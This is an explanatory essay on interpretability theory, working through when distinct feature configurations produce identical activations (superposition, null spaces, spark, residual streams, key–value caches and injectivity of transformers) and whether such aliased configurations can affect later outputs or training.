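# Whether feature configurations with identical activations can affect a model's behavior

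## Features, activations and aliasing

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them using weights set during training, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the resulting list to the next layer. The numbers a network computes at some point for a given input are its activations at that point. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) writes this computation as a recursion in which the activations at layer 0 are the input, those at each later layer are a fixed function of those at the layer before, and those at the last layer are the output. A language model processes text as a sequence of words and parts of words, and computes one list of activations at every layer for each position in the sequence. The length of this list is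 the layer's width, m. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives 4,096 as a typical width for a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. The field works with features because a single activation often has no clear meaning on its own. A feature is roughly a property whose value the network may encode, such as whether a text is in French or mentions a dog. There may be a great many features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that language models encode information about people whose names presumably appear less than once in a million tokens. It also shows, in small networks, that a layer can encode more features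 than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions, which is called superposition. The paper traces this idea to earlier work by Arora and colleagues on word vectors that seemed to be sums of the vectors for a word's several senses.

A feature configuration is the set of values that all features take on one input. Two different configurations are aliased if they produce exactly the same activations, which can happen when features outnumber dimensions. Can the difference between two aliased configurations still affect what the network does? If not, does interpretability need to recover only the distinctions the network can use?

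### The encoding

Suppose there are n features, and let f = (f₁, …, fₙ) be their values on one input. In the simplest model each feature has a direction of its own, a vector wᵢ of length m, and the activation vector h is the sum of these directions, each scaled by the value of its feature:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ = Wf.

W is the m × n matrix whose columns are the directions w₁ to wₙ. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) base their survey of the theory, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, on this equation, and *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) uses the same sum to describe what a single layer encodes. A feature is active on an input when its value is not zero, and s is the number of features active at once.

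Features can be highly nonlinear functions of the input, such as whether a text is in French. Elhage and colleagues claim linearity only for the step from feature values to activations. The best-known evidence for this linearity comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) gives similar evidence from images. When a vision network was run on a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball and a picture of both, the sum of the first two activation vectors approximated the vector for the combined picture. Over ten such examples, the match was closer than a baseline in activation space (p < 10⁻⁵), while the raw pixels showed no such effect (p ≈ 0.88).

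Ten examples are not many, and there are known exceptions. Shi and colleagues cite studies in which a quantity varies along a curved surface or a single concept takes up several dimensions, and they add a residual term to the equation for whatever the sum leaves out. So h = Wf is an idealization, but the definition of aliasing does not depend on it. Two configurations are aliased when the encoding, linear or not, sends them to the same point. If the encoding is linear, all such pairs are easy to find.

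A toy experiment by Elhage and colleagues gives a fairly clear explanation of why training produces overlapping directions in small networks. They generated artificial features, each of which was zero with some fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. A network compressed these n values to h = Wf and was trained to reconstruct them as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where b is a learned offset and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With five features, two dimensions and no sparsity, the network represented the two most important features in one dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it represented four features, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, as a pentagon. Overlapping directions interfere, so a readout along one also picks up part of whatever is active along its neighbours. But sparse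 features are seldom active together, and the ReLU removes negative interference, so representing the additional features reduces the reconstruction error more than the interference increases it.

### The null space

Because the encoding is linear, two configurations f and f′ have the same activations, Wf = Wf′, exactly when W(f − f′) = 0. The null space of W is the set of vectors v for which Wv = 0. These vectors are the changes to the feature values that leave every activation unchanged. Two different configurations are therefore aliased if and only if their difference lies in the null space. If v is in the null space, then f + v, f + 2v and f − v all have the same activations as f, whatever f is.

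The null space of W has dimension n minus the rank of W. Since the rank cannot exceed m, the dimension is at least n − m. For a million features at width 4,096, that is at least 995,904 dimensions. If f may be any list of n real numbers, aliasing is therefore unavoidable whenever n exceeds m, and every activation vector that W can produce comes from infinitely many configurations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues compare this to a shadow that many different solid objects could cast. Training can change which differences between configurations fall into the null space, but it cannot eliminate aliasing.

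Aliasing is closely linked to how people define superposition. Elhage and colleagues say a linear representation is in superposition when the matrix WᵀW has no inverse. Because the squared length of Wv equals vᵀWᵀWv, WᵀW sends a nonzero vector to zero exactly when W does. Superposition in their sense is therefore equivalent to the existence of aliased configurations when f is unrestricted. Shi and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires the directions to overlap and a single decoder (a procedure that estimates feature values from activations) to recover each feature to within a stated error. That error is averaged over the inputs that occur, so it can be very small even when some configurations have identical activations. This can happen with only two features in one dimension.

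### Two features on a line

Let W = [1, −1], so that h = f₁ − f₂. Let f₁ be 1 when a text is in French and 0 otherwise, and let f₂ be 1 when it mentions a dog and 0 otherwise. A French text that doesn't mention a dog gives (1, 0) and h = 1. A text in another language that mentions a dog gives (0, 1) and h = −1. A text with neither property gives (0, 0) and a French text that mentions a dog gives (1, 1), so both have h = 0 and the two configurations are aliased. Their difference is (1, 1), and the null space of W is the set of all multiples of (1, 1). If the features can take intermediate values, many more configurations collide, such as (0.7, 0.2) and (0.5, 0), which both give h = 0.5.

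The alternatives to W = [1, −1] also have collisions. Elhage and colleagues compare it with W = [1, 0] and W = [0, 1], which each keep one feature and discard the other. With [1, 0], the configurations (0, 0) and (0, 1) both give 0, so mentioning a dog never changes the activation. Storing two features in a single dimension always loses one direction of difference, and W determines which. With [1, −1], information is lost only when both features are active.

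How useful that is depends on how often the features are active together. Shi and colleagues calculate this for features that are each independently 1 with probability p. Reading f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h) is correct for three of the four patterns. On (1, 1) it returns (0, 0), an error in both features, which happens with probability p², so the total expected squared error is 2p². Keeping one feature and always guessing 0 for the other has an expected error of p, so the shared code has the lower error whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.01 the errors are 0.0002 and 0.01, and the shared code recovers about 99% of the variance of each feature. However, no function of h can distinguish (0, 0) from (1, 1).

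### Three features in a plane

The other standard case places three directions of length 1 in a plane, at 120° to each other:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2).

The activation vector is h = (f₁ − (f₂ + f₃)/2, (√3/2)(f₂ − f₃)). If h is zero, the second entry gives f₂ = f₃, and the first then gives f₁ = f₂, so the null space is the set of multiples of (1, 1, 1). Any configuration (t, t, t) therefore has the same activation vector as when no feature is active. Adding (1, 1, 1) to any other configuration also leaves h unchanged, so (1, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1) have the same activation vector.

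When only one feature is active, a ReLU readout recovers all three values exactly, whatever the feature's positive value. For (t, t, t), the same readout returns three zeros, and Shi and colleagues note that its error grows without limit as t increases. A better decoder would not help, because (t, t, t) and the empty configuration give it the same input.

If the features can only be on or off, the only two patterns with the same activation vector are all on and all off. Two patterns share an activation vector only if their difference is a multiple of (1, 1, 1). Each entry of that difference is −1, 0 or 1, so for two distinct patterns it must be (1, 1, 1) or its negative. The eight patterns therefore produce seven distinct activation vectors.

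Both arrangements appeared when Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions at many levels of sparsity. The feature directions settled into shapes that included opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. They also explain why the triangle is a good choice when the features are equally important and equally sparse. The best single direction to give up is then (1, 1, 1), because the features are hardly ever all active at once. They suspect that such regular shapes are at least partly specific to the toy model, so one should not expect to find exact opposite pairs and perfect triangles in a large language model. But the null space exists whatever shape the directions take, as long as n exceeds m.

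### What sparsity rules out

So far f could take any values. Suppose instead that at most s features are active on any input. Two such configurations differ in at most 2s entries. If they are aliased, their difference is a nonzero vector in the null space of W, so some weighted sum of at most 2s columns of W is zero, with weights that are not all zero. No such sum exists if every set of 2s columns is linearly independent, meaning that a weighted sum of them is zero only when all the weights are zero. In that case, no two of these configurations are aliased.

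The converse also holds. If some 2s columns are linearly dependent, they can be combined into zero using weights that are not all zero. If f has s of these weights and f′ has the other s with their signs reversed, then each configuration has at most s active features, and Wf = Wf′. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) states the condition as an "if and only if".

The spark of a matrix is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent, a notion that *Sparse Signal Processing with Frame Theory* (2012) credits to Donoho and Elad. The condition above is equivalent to spark(W) > 2s. According to *Theory and Applications of Compressed Sensing* (2012), the spark lies between 2 and m + 1. It can't exceed m + 1 because any m + 1 vectors in m dimensions are linearly dependent. The guarantee can therefore hold for at most s = m/2 active features, or 2,048 at width 4,096.

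This limit does not depend on n, the number of features. If each feature has the direction (1, t, t², …, tᵐ⁻¹) for a different number t, any m of these directions are linearly independent, by a classical result about polynomials. The spark is therefore m + 1 however many features there are. In exact arithmetic, a layer of width 4,096 could give every configuration of up to 2,048 active features its own activation vector, whether there are a million features or a billion. Many of those vectors would be extremely close together, which matters once there is noise or rounding.

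The existence of a good matrix is not evidence that a trained network has one. Barin-Pacela and colleagues remark that the spark is usually intractable to compute. Even when the directions are well spread out, two sparse configurations can produce the same activation vector, as an example in *Sparse Signal Processing with Frame Theory* shows. In a four-dimensional version, two features have the directions (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0), and two others have the directions ½(1, 1, 1, 1) and ½(1, −1, 1, −1). Activating either pair alone at strength 1 produces the activation vector (1, 0, 1, 0). The general version combines the coordinate directions with a set of complex-valued waves. In 4,096 dimensions, one set of 64 active features produces the same activation vector as another set of 64, even though no two of the directions overlap by more than 1/64.

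### Which configurations can occur

The sparse condition allows negative feature values, and this can determine whether aliasing occurs. In the example of three directions in a plane, any two directions are linearly independent, so different configurations with one active feature never give the same activation vector. If up to two features can be active, they sometimes do. For example, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) give the same vector because w₁ + w₂ = −w₃. But if feature values must be nonnegative, there is no aliasing among configurations with at most two active features, even with the same matrix. Two aliased configurations must differ by a multiple of (1, 1, 1), so one exceeds the other by the same positive amount in all three entries and must therefore have all three features active.

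A claim about aliasing must therefore specify the admissible configurations, meaning those that can occur on the inputs under discussion. Aliasing occurs exactly when two different admissible configurations differ by a vector in the null space. For example, if the two features on the line are "entirely in French" and "entirely in Japanese", no text has both, so (1, 1) is not admissible and W = [1, −1] encodes the pair without collision. If the features are instead "contains French" and "contains Japanese", a single text containing both languages makes (1, 1) admissible, and the collision returns.

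I think much of the difficulty in practice is that nobody has a list of the admissible configurations, meaning those that a language model's inputs can produce. The set also depends on which inputs are considered. Barin-Pacela and colleagues study a shift in which some pairs of features occur together during training and a new pairing of the same features appears only in the test. Such a shift enlarges the admissible set and can create aliased pairs of configurations without any change to the network's weights.

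### Three meanings of "feature"

The argument so far has treated f as given. This is true in a toy model, where the experimenter generates f. In a trained network, someone has to define the features, and the literature has not settled on a definition. Elhage and colleagues weigh several and tentatively favor "a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to". Joshi and colleagues use "feature" for any subspace of a representation, interpretable or not, and complain that different papers use the word for different quantities. The relevant question for aliasing is where a feature's value comes from.

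A feature may be defined as a property of the input, or of the situation that produced the input. Whether a text is in French, for example, does not depend on what any network computes. Klindt and colleagues start from features of this kind, which they treat as hidden variables that generate the data, though they grant that the more widely accepted view takes features to be extracted from the data. Aliasing is possible under this definition because two texts can differ in a property while the network computes the same activations for both. Properties of the situation can also be aliased when the text is identical. A message may have the same words whether or not its author believed it, and the same words produce the same activations. Klindt and colleagues exclude this second case by assuming that the data determine the hidden variables.

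A feature's value may instead be defined as a function of the activations, φ(h). Examples are the output of a neuron, the component of h along some direction, and the score of a classifier trained on h. If h = h′, then φ(h) = φ(h′), so aliasing is impossible by definition. This holds for every network, so it is not evidence that a particular network has kept any given property of its input.

Finally, a feature value may be a coefficient in a sum that reproduces the activations. Sparse autoencoders produce such values; they are trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned list. In this case, a single activation vector can have several descriptions. In the four-dimensional example, (1, 0, 1, 0) is the sum of the first pair of directions and also the sum of the other pair. Both descriptions are exact and use two directions, so we can't choose between them by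 preferring shorter sums. If the directions are also unknown, even more descriptions are possible. Barin-Pacela and colleagues show that for any invertible matrix M, the product Wf of directions and coefficients equals (WM)(M⁻¹f), which gives the same activations with different directions and coefficients. Additional assumptions, especially sparsity, can narrow the choice. But Joshi and colleagues stress that a sparse autoencoder's description may not be the only sparse one, even if it reconstructs the activations well.

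These meanings are easy to confuse because a single number can fit all three. The encoder of a sparse autoencoder computes its values from h, so they are functions of the activations. They also serve as coefficients in a sum, and researchers label them with properties of the text. Suppose a text has all three properties in the plane example at strength t. Its activation vector is zero, so the encoder returns the same values as it would for a text with none of the properties, and the shortest exact description of the vector is the empty sum. That sum reconstructs the vector perfectly but omits all three properties of the text. It is a substantive question whether the network's later behaviour could still reflect those properties only when "feature" means a property of the input.

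## Why identical activations imply identical later behavior

Suppose that two feature configurations, f and f′, are aliased. There is a short argument that the difference between them cannot affect anything the network does afterwards:

1. The later computation depends on the input only through the network's complete state, a set of stored values through which every path from the input to that computation passes.
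2. f and f′ produce the same complete state.
3. Therefore, every later output is the same for f as for f′.

The proof takes one line. Working out which values belong to the complete state is harder, because the state often includes more than a single activation vector.

State is a standard concept in control theory. *State-space Models* (Frazzoli, 2011) defines a system's state at a given time as the information needed, together with later inputs, to predict its later outputs uniquely. The argument therefore compares cases with the same later inputs. If two people send a chatbot the same message and only one of them believes what they wrote, the chatbot is in the same state in both cases. But the two people may write different second messages, and the chatbot's replies may then differ too.

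### The proof

First suppose that h is the complete state and that the later computation g is deterministic, so the output is y = g(h). Since a function has only one value for each input, h = h′ implies g(h) = g(h′). If g consists of many layers, equal activations at one layer give equal activations at the next, and so on up to the output.

Language models usually choose each token (a word or part of a word) at random from a distribution that they compute. To cover this case, let y = g(h, r), where r stands for random numbers that are independent of f. For any set A of possible outputs,

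P(y ∈ A | f) = P(g(h, r) ∈ A) = P(g(h′, r) ∈ A) = P(y ∈ A | f′).

The first and last steps hold because r is independent of which configuration occurred. The middle step uses h = h′. Two runs may still produce different texts, as two runs on the same configuration may, but every text has the same probability under f as under f′. If both runs use the same random numbers, the texts are identical.

Independence can fail if a server computes its random seed from the prompt. Two prompts that lead to the same h can then get different seeds and so different replies. Because the seed carries information about the prompt that h does not, the complete state must include the seed.

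The proof does not use the equation h = Wf, so it also holds for nonlinear encodings and any number of active features. Linearity and sparsity help determine which configurations are aliased, but the proof applies to any aliased pair.

The proof also holds for any function g. Shi and colleagues distinguish several families of decoders, from linear maps to sparse optimization methods. The largest family contains all measurable maps, which include practically any function one could write down. Each of these decoders returns the same output for f and f′, however much computation it uses.

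*TIDE* (Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues, 2026) derives a lower bound on the resulting error. Suppose a task requires two tokens to produce outputs a distance C apart. If their activations are identical, the later layers produce the same output for both, which is at least C/2 from one of the required outputs. Adding parameters to the later layers does not lower this minimum error. The bound also covers activations that are merely close, with the additional assumption of a limit on how sharply the later layers respond to small changes.

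### The data-processing inequality

The argument above concerns one pair of configurations. Information theory has a related result about averages over all configurations. The mutual information between two quantities, I(a; b), is the average amount by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other, usually measured in bits. If f affects the output only through h, so that f → h → output, the data-processing inequality states that

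I(f; output) ≤ I(f; h).

In plain words, later processing can lose information about the features but cannot add any.

For example, let W = [1, −1] again, and suppose the four on/off patterns of the two features are equally likely. Identifying the pattern takes 2 bits. The activation h is 1 a quarter of the time, −1 a quarter of the time and 0 half of the time, so it provides 1.5 bits about f. No output that depends on f only through h can provide more. Half a bit is missing because, in the half of cases where h = 0, one bit remains undetermined: whether both features are active or neither is.

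If each feature is active with probability 0.01 instead, the loss is about 0.0015 of the 0.16 bits, or less than 1%. This average is misleading if the rare configuration (1, 1) is the one that matters.

The inequality limits the amount of information, not how easy it is to use. In *Bottlenecked Transformers*, Oomerjee, Fountas and colleagues (2025) added a second network that periodically rewrites a language model's stored internal values while the model solves a problem, and they reported gains of up to 6.6 percentage points on mathematics benchmarks. The second network sees only the stored values, so the rewritten values cannot contain more information about the problem than the originals. The gains must come from what the second network learned in training about using that information. The paper also claims that rewriting always reduces the information about the input, but the inequality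 allows it to stay the same, as it does whenever the rewriting is reversible.

### Paths around the activation vector

Premise 1 fails for h if the input can reach the output without passing through h. Suppose a network computes h = f₁ − f₂ in its first layer. It also has a skip connection, which carries a value past one or more layers, and this connection takes k = f₂ directly to the last layer. The last layer computes

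y = h + 2k = f₁ + f₂.

The configurations (0, 0) and (1, 1) both give h = 0, but their outputs are 0 and 2. This does not contradict the proof, because the complete state is the pair (h, k), which is (0, 0) in one case and (0, 1) in the other.

More generally, if the skip connection carries k = Vf, two configurations f and f′ have the same complete state exactly when f − f′ lies in the null spaces of both W and V. In the example, the null space of W consists of the multiples of (1, 1) and that of V consists of the multiples of (1, 0), so they share only the zero vector and no aliasing remains. A skip connection that carried 3f₁ − 3f₂ would not remove the aliasing, because it has the same null space as W.

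Transformers have skip connections throughout, so each layer computes an update from its input vector and adds it to that vector. The running sum is the residual stream. After each addition, it includes both what came through the layer and what went around it. The neurons inside a layer are not a complete state, because the residual stream goes around them. Two inputs can therefore produce identical neuron activations in one layer and still lead to different outputs.

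In some recent networks, even the vector that enters a layer is not enough. *Attention Residuals* (Kimi Team, 2026) replaces the running sum with a weighted sum of the outputs of all preceding layers. In the notation of *Depth Memory* (2026), the input to layer l is

α₀v₀ + α₁v₁ + … + αₗ₋₁vₗ₋₁,

where v₀ is the token's embedding (the vector that the network first assigns to it), vᵢ is the output of layer i, and the weights are specific to layer l. Layer 20 can read the output of layer 3 directly, so two inputs that give layer 10 the same vector may separate again later. The complete state at one position consists of all the earlier outputs.

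One version of this design saves memory by adding the outputs together in groups, so that later layers read only the sum for each completed group. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model with groups of eight layers. The summing introduces another source of aliasing. If two inputs produce different outputs within a group but the same sum, later layers receive the same value from that group.

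In other models, the tokens also affect some layers directly. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) describes Engram, a module that uses the most recent tokens to look up vectors in a large table and adds them to the residual stream at selected layers. According to *Let the Gate Decide* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash does this in blocks 2 and 15 (a block is an attention layer and the layer after it), using the last two, three and four tokens. The residual stream determines how strongly the model weights the retrieved vectors, but not which vectors it retrieves. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) notes that this lets a system with such tables fetch the vectors in advance.

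Suppose two prompts had identical residual vectors after block 10 but differed in their last four tokens. Block 15 could then retrieve different vectors for them, making their residual vectors differ again, so the complete state between blocks 2 and 15 must include the last four tokens. Chen and colleagues report that setting the tables to zero lowers the model's accuracy from 52.4% to 15.6% on PopQA, a set of questions about little-known people and works. The model therefore relies heavily on the tables, although the experiment does not show that two prompts ever have identical residual vectors.

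The lookup also merges some distinct tokens. Before using the table, the model maps its 129,280 tokens to 99,092 identifiers. Tokens that differ only in capitalization, for example, get the same identifier, so the lookup can't distinguish them.

Jaiswal and colleagues add a path of this kind at every layer because, they write, in a standard transformer a distinction between tokens that the intermediate layers erase is "permanently lost to all subsequent computation". As evidence, they compared the activations for pairs such as "their" and "there" in otherwise identical sentences, using a model with about a billion parameters. The activations were very close in most layers but grew further apart in the last few. This is evidence that the earlier layers had not fully erased the distinction. A standard transformer has no path around the residual stream, so if the vectors had been identical in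 the middle layers, the last layers could not have separated them.

### The complete state of a transformer

A language model has a residual vector for each position in the text, and positions exchange information through attention. In an attention layer, every position computes a query, a key and a value from its residual vector. It compares its query with the keys at its own and all earlier positions, converts the results into weights that sum to 1, and uses these weights to average the values. It then adds a linear function of this average to its residual vector. To avoid recomputing the keys and values of past positions for each new token, the model stores them at every layer in a key–value cache, as *InfoFlow KV* (2026) explains.

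The model computes the next-token distribution from the final-layer vector at the last position. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, study this vector because it "alone drives next-token prediction". If two prompts produce the same vector, they have the same next-token distribution. The distributions of later tokens may still differ, because later positions also read the cache.

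A network with one attention layer is enough to show this. Suppose each value is a single number and the keys depend only on position. Prompt A has the values 1 and −1 at its first two positions, and prompt B has −1 and 1. Both prompts end with the same third token, whose value is 0. This token's query matches all three keys equally, so its attention output is the average of the values, which is 0 for both prompts. The final vector at the last position is therefore the same for both, and so is the distribution of the fourth token.

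Suppose both prompts continue with the same fourth token, whose value is also 0. Its query gives the first position a weight of 1/2 and each of the other three positions a weight of 1/6. The attention output is 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3 for prompt A and −1/3 for prompt B. The final vectors were identical at the end of the prompts because averaging had removed the difference from the last position, but the cache still contained it, so the distribution of the fifth token can differ.

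If two runs of a standard transformer have identical residual vectors at every position of some layer, they will have the same next-token distribution, as Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*. The queries, keys and values of a layer are fixed functions of the residual vectors that enter it, so those vectors determine the vectors that enter the next layer, and so on through the last layer.

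They also tested this on a model with 135 million parameters. They ran it on a question about the capital of Australia and copied the residual vectors from that run into a run on a question about the language of France. Whichever of the 30 layers they used, the second run then gave exactly the same output distribution as the first. This is a useful check of the software but adds little to the proof, since the architecture already guarantees the result.

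The proof covers only the next token. Suppose two prompts have different vectors at layer 4 but identical vectors at layer 10, at every position. Their next-token distributions are the same. But the next token must itself pass through every layer, and at each one it attends to the keys and values computed there for earlier positions. At layer 4 these differ between the two prompts, so the new token's vector can differ from there on. Ruling this out requires identical keys and values in the lower layers too.

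For the same reason, one residual vector per position can replace the whole cache only if it comes from the bottom of the network. A vector from layer 10 is not enough to compute the keys at layer 4. At the bottom, the vector is the token's embedding, and recovering the cache means running the earlier layers again. Qasim and colleagues propose replacing the cache with one residual vector per position, which for Gemma 3 4B would take 5 kilobytes per token instead of 136.

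Oomerjee and colleagues describe the state between one token and the next as the keys and values at all layers and positions, together with the final-layer vector at the last position. Once the model has chosen the next token, it no longer needs that vector, because it computes everything afterwards from the cached keys and values and the chosen token.

For a standard transformer with fixed weights and the same later inputs, the cases are as follows:

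| If these values are identical for two prompts | then this is identical too |
|---|---|
| Final-layer vector at the last position | Distribution of the next token |
| Residual vectors at all positions of one layer | Distribution of the next token, and all activations above that layer on the prompt |
| Residual vectors at all positions of one layer, and the keys and values of all lower layers | Distribution of every continuation |
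| Keys and values of all layers, and the final-layer vector at the last position | Distribution of every continuation |

In some models, the state must include more. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the lookup for a new token uses up to three tokens before it, so the state includes those tokens. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which Chen and colleagues also study, combines each retrieved vector with those from three, six and nine positions earlier, so its state must also include some of these earlier vectors.

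Position numbers also matter. In 29 of the 34 layers of Gemma 3 4B, attention reaches back only a limited distance. When Qasim and colleagues recomputed the keys and values without tracking this window, accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how a passage continues, fell from 49.2% to 25.0%, about chance.

The complete state is therefore much larger than the vector h that interpretability researchers usually study. In Gemma 3 4B, a residual vector has 2,560 entries, while the cache has 69,632 for each position. The cache entries are not independent, since they are all functions of the same tokens. But showing that a distinction cannot affect later text requires showing that it is missing from all of them. Finding two prompts with the same vector at one position and layer is not enough.

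### Training on aliased configurations

So far the weights have been fixed. During training they change, and aliased configurations can change them in different ways.

Let h = Wf, and let δ be the gradient of the loss with respect to h, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each entry of h. The entry of W in row i and column j affects the loss only through hᵢ, and its effect on hᵢ is proportional to fⱼ. The gradient with respect to that entry is therefore δᵢfⱼ, and for the whole matrix it is δfᵀ. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

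W_new = W − ηδfᵀ.

If f and f′ are aliased and have the same training target, they give the same δ, because the loss depends on the input only through h. The weights after h also receive the same update, but the updates to W are −ηδfᵀ and −ηδf′ᵀ, which differ unless δ is zero.

Take W = [1, −1], and compare f = (1, 1) with f′ = (0, 0), so that h = 0 for both. Let the output be h itself, the target 1 and the loss ½(h − 1)². Then δ = h − 1 = −1. With a learning rate of 0.1, one update on (1, 1) gives

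W_new = [1, −1] + 0.1 × [1, 1] = [1.1, −0.9].

After one update, the activation is 0.2 for (1, 1) and still 0 for (0, 0), so the two configurations are no longer aliased. An update on (0, 0) would have left W unchanged, because f′ᵀ is zero, so they would have remained aliased.

If the features can only be on or off, all four patterns now have different activations: 0, 1.1, −0.9 and 0.2. If they can take any real values, some aliasing must remain because two features share one dimension. The null space is now the multiples of (0.9, 1.1) instead of (1, 1).

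The general rule is simple. Let v = f′ − f be the difference between two aliased configurations, so that Wv = 0. After one update on f,

W_newv = −ηδ(fᵀv).

The update separates the pair exactly when δ and fᵀv are both nonzero. In the example of three directions in a plane, (1, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1) are aliased, and v = (1, 1, 1), so fᵀv is 1 for the first configuration and 4 for the second. With the same target and learning rate, training on (2, 1, 1) moves the pair four times as far apart as training on (1, 0, 0), even though the two configurations had the same activations and loss before the update.

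This is consistent with the proof, because a training step uses the gradient for W, which depends on f directly and not only through h. Predicting the network's behavior after training therefore requires knowing the weights, any running averages the training algorithm keeps, and the training inputs that later updates will use.

Token embedding is one simple case in which W is a literal weight matrix in a real network and f is its input. Here f has a 1 for the token that occurs and a 0 for every other token. Nikolaou and colleagues note that if two tokens had exactly the same embedding, swapping them in a prompt would leave all activations unchanged. They argue that standard training almost never produces such duplicates. If a model did have one and used separate weights for its output, an update on a text containing only one of the two tokens would normally change only that token's embedding,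 which would end the aliasing. Jaiswal and colleagues point out that a token's embedding receives a gradient only when the token occurs. They estimate that in a training run of 200 billion tokens, the rarest tokens receive about 1,660 updates and the most common ones 1.66 billion.

In later layers, f is usually not available as a list of numbers. If a layer computes h = Ua from the activations a below it, the gradient for U is δaᵀ, so two inputs with the same h can produce different updates to U if their a differs. If two inputs have identical activations from the embeddings up, as when two people with different beliefs send the same message, they produce identical updates unless the training targets differ.

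The same can happen after deployment if a developer trains on past conversations. Two prompts that put the model in the same complete state lead to the same distribution of replies. But the saved conversations include the prompts, so a model trained on those conversations may later respond to the two prompts differently.

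## Whether language models ever produce exactly identical activations

The proof in the previous section holds for any two aliased configurations, but it does not show that two real prompts ever produce identical activations. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that in a standard transformer they almost never do. Let θ stand for all of the model's parameters, and let r(s; θ) be the final-layer vector at the last position of a prompt s. If the model starts from random parameters and training takes a finite number of gradient steps, then with probability one

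r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

for every two different prompts s and s′. A map that never sends two inputs to the same point is injective. Two prompts with the same vector would be a collision.

The vector r is only a small part of the complete state, so if r differs between two prompts, their complete states differ too. The result is therefore stronger than the argument about aliasing requires.

### Why collisions have probability zero

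For example, a layer with two features and one dimension has the activation h = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂, where each feature is either 0 or 1. The four patterns give the activations 0, w₁, w₂ and w₁ + w₂. Two of these are equal only if w₁ = 0, w₂ = 0, w₁ = w₂ or w₁ + w₂ = 0. Each equation describes a line in the plane of possible weights, and a line has no area. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution therefore avoid all four lines with probability one. The matrix W = [1, −1] from the earlier examples has a collision because it lies on the line w₁ + w₂ = 0.

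In a transformer, the parameters that cause a collision form a much more complicated set, but it still has measure zero, which is the counterpart of zero area in many dimensions. For two prompts s and s′, let

D(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖².

D(θ) is zero exactly when the prompts collide. A transformer combines its parameters through sums, products, exponentials and other smooth operations, so D is real-analytic, meaning it equals its Taylor series near every point. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. Finding one θ with D(θ) > 0 rules out the first case.

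Nikolaou and colleagues construct such a θ for every pair. If the prompts differ in length or in their last token, they set all the weights inside the layers to zero. The vector r is then the last token's embedding plus a vector for its position, and they choose these vectors so that r differs between the two prompts. If the prompts differ only at earlier positions, they make one attention head at the last position attend almost entirely to the first position where the prompts differ and copy information about the token there. There are finitely many prompts and so finitely many pairs, and a finite union of sets of measure zero also has measure zero.

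Some architectures have no such θ. In a network with one attention layer and no information about position, the last vector depends on which tokens came earlier but not on their order, so the prompts "a b c" and "b a c" collide whatever the weights are. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) states the general rule that, at each layer, either some pair of prompts collides for all parameters, or collisions occur only for a set of parameters of measure zero.

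Training could in principle move the parameters into that set. For example, if a model has a single parameter w, a loss of ½(w − 1)², and a step size of 1, one gradient step takes every starting value to exactly 1. Nikolaou and colleagues show that this kind of collapse doesn't happen to a transformer trained on the usual next-token loss with step sizes between 0 and 1. The determinant of a step's derivative measures how much the step stretches or shrinks volume. This determinant is real-analytic and not zero everywhere, so it is nonzero almost everywhere. A step therefore cannot flatten a region of positive volume into a set of measure zero. The result holds for any choice of training batches.

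### Assumptions and exceptions

The proof assumes real-analytic activation functions, initial parameters drawn from a continuous distribution, a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. The first assumption is realistic, since all 18 language models that Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed use functions such as GELU and SiLU, which are smooth relatives of ReLU. The proof does not cover ReLU itself because it has a corner at zero.

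They also name ways to produce collisions deliberately. One is to give two tokens the same embedding, as the previous section described. Another is to give two positions the same position vector and tune the other weights to suppress every other sign of position. Quantization, which rounds numbers to a few bits, can also cause collisions.

The theorem assumes continuous parameters, but von Strauss points out that real computers store each parameter in a fixed number of bits, so the possible parameter settings form a finite grid. A finite grid has measure zero, so the theorem alone does not rule out that every setting on it produces collisions. He also says the proof does not cover gradient clipping or low-precision updates, and calls injectivity under such methods an open problem.

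Some long prompts must produce identical last-position vectors, because there are more possible prompts than possible vectors. A vector with 4,096 entries of 16 bits each can take at most 2^65,536 values. With a vocabulary of 128,255 tokens, the size that Nikolaou and colleagues give for Llama-3.1-8B, the number of possible prompts exceeds this limit once prompts reach about 3,900 tokens. This does not imply that any complete states are identical, because the key–value cache grows with the prompt.

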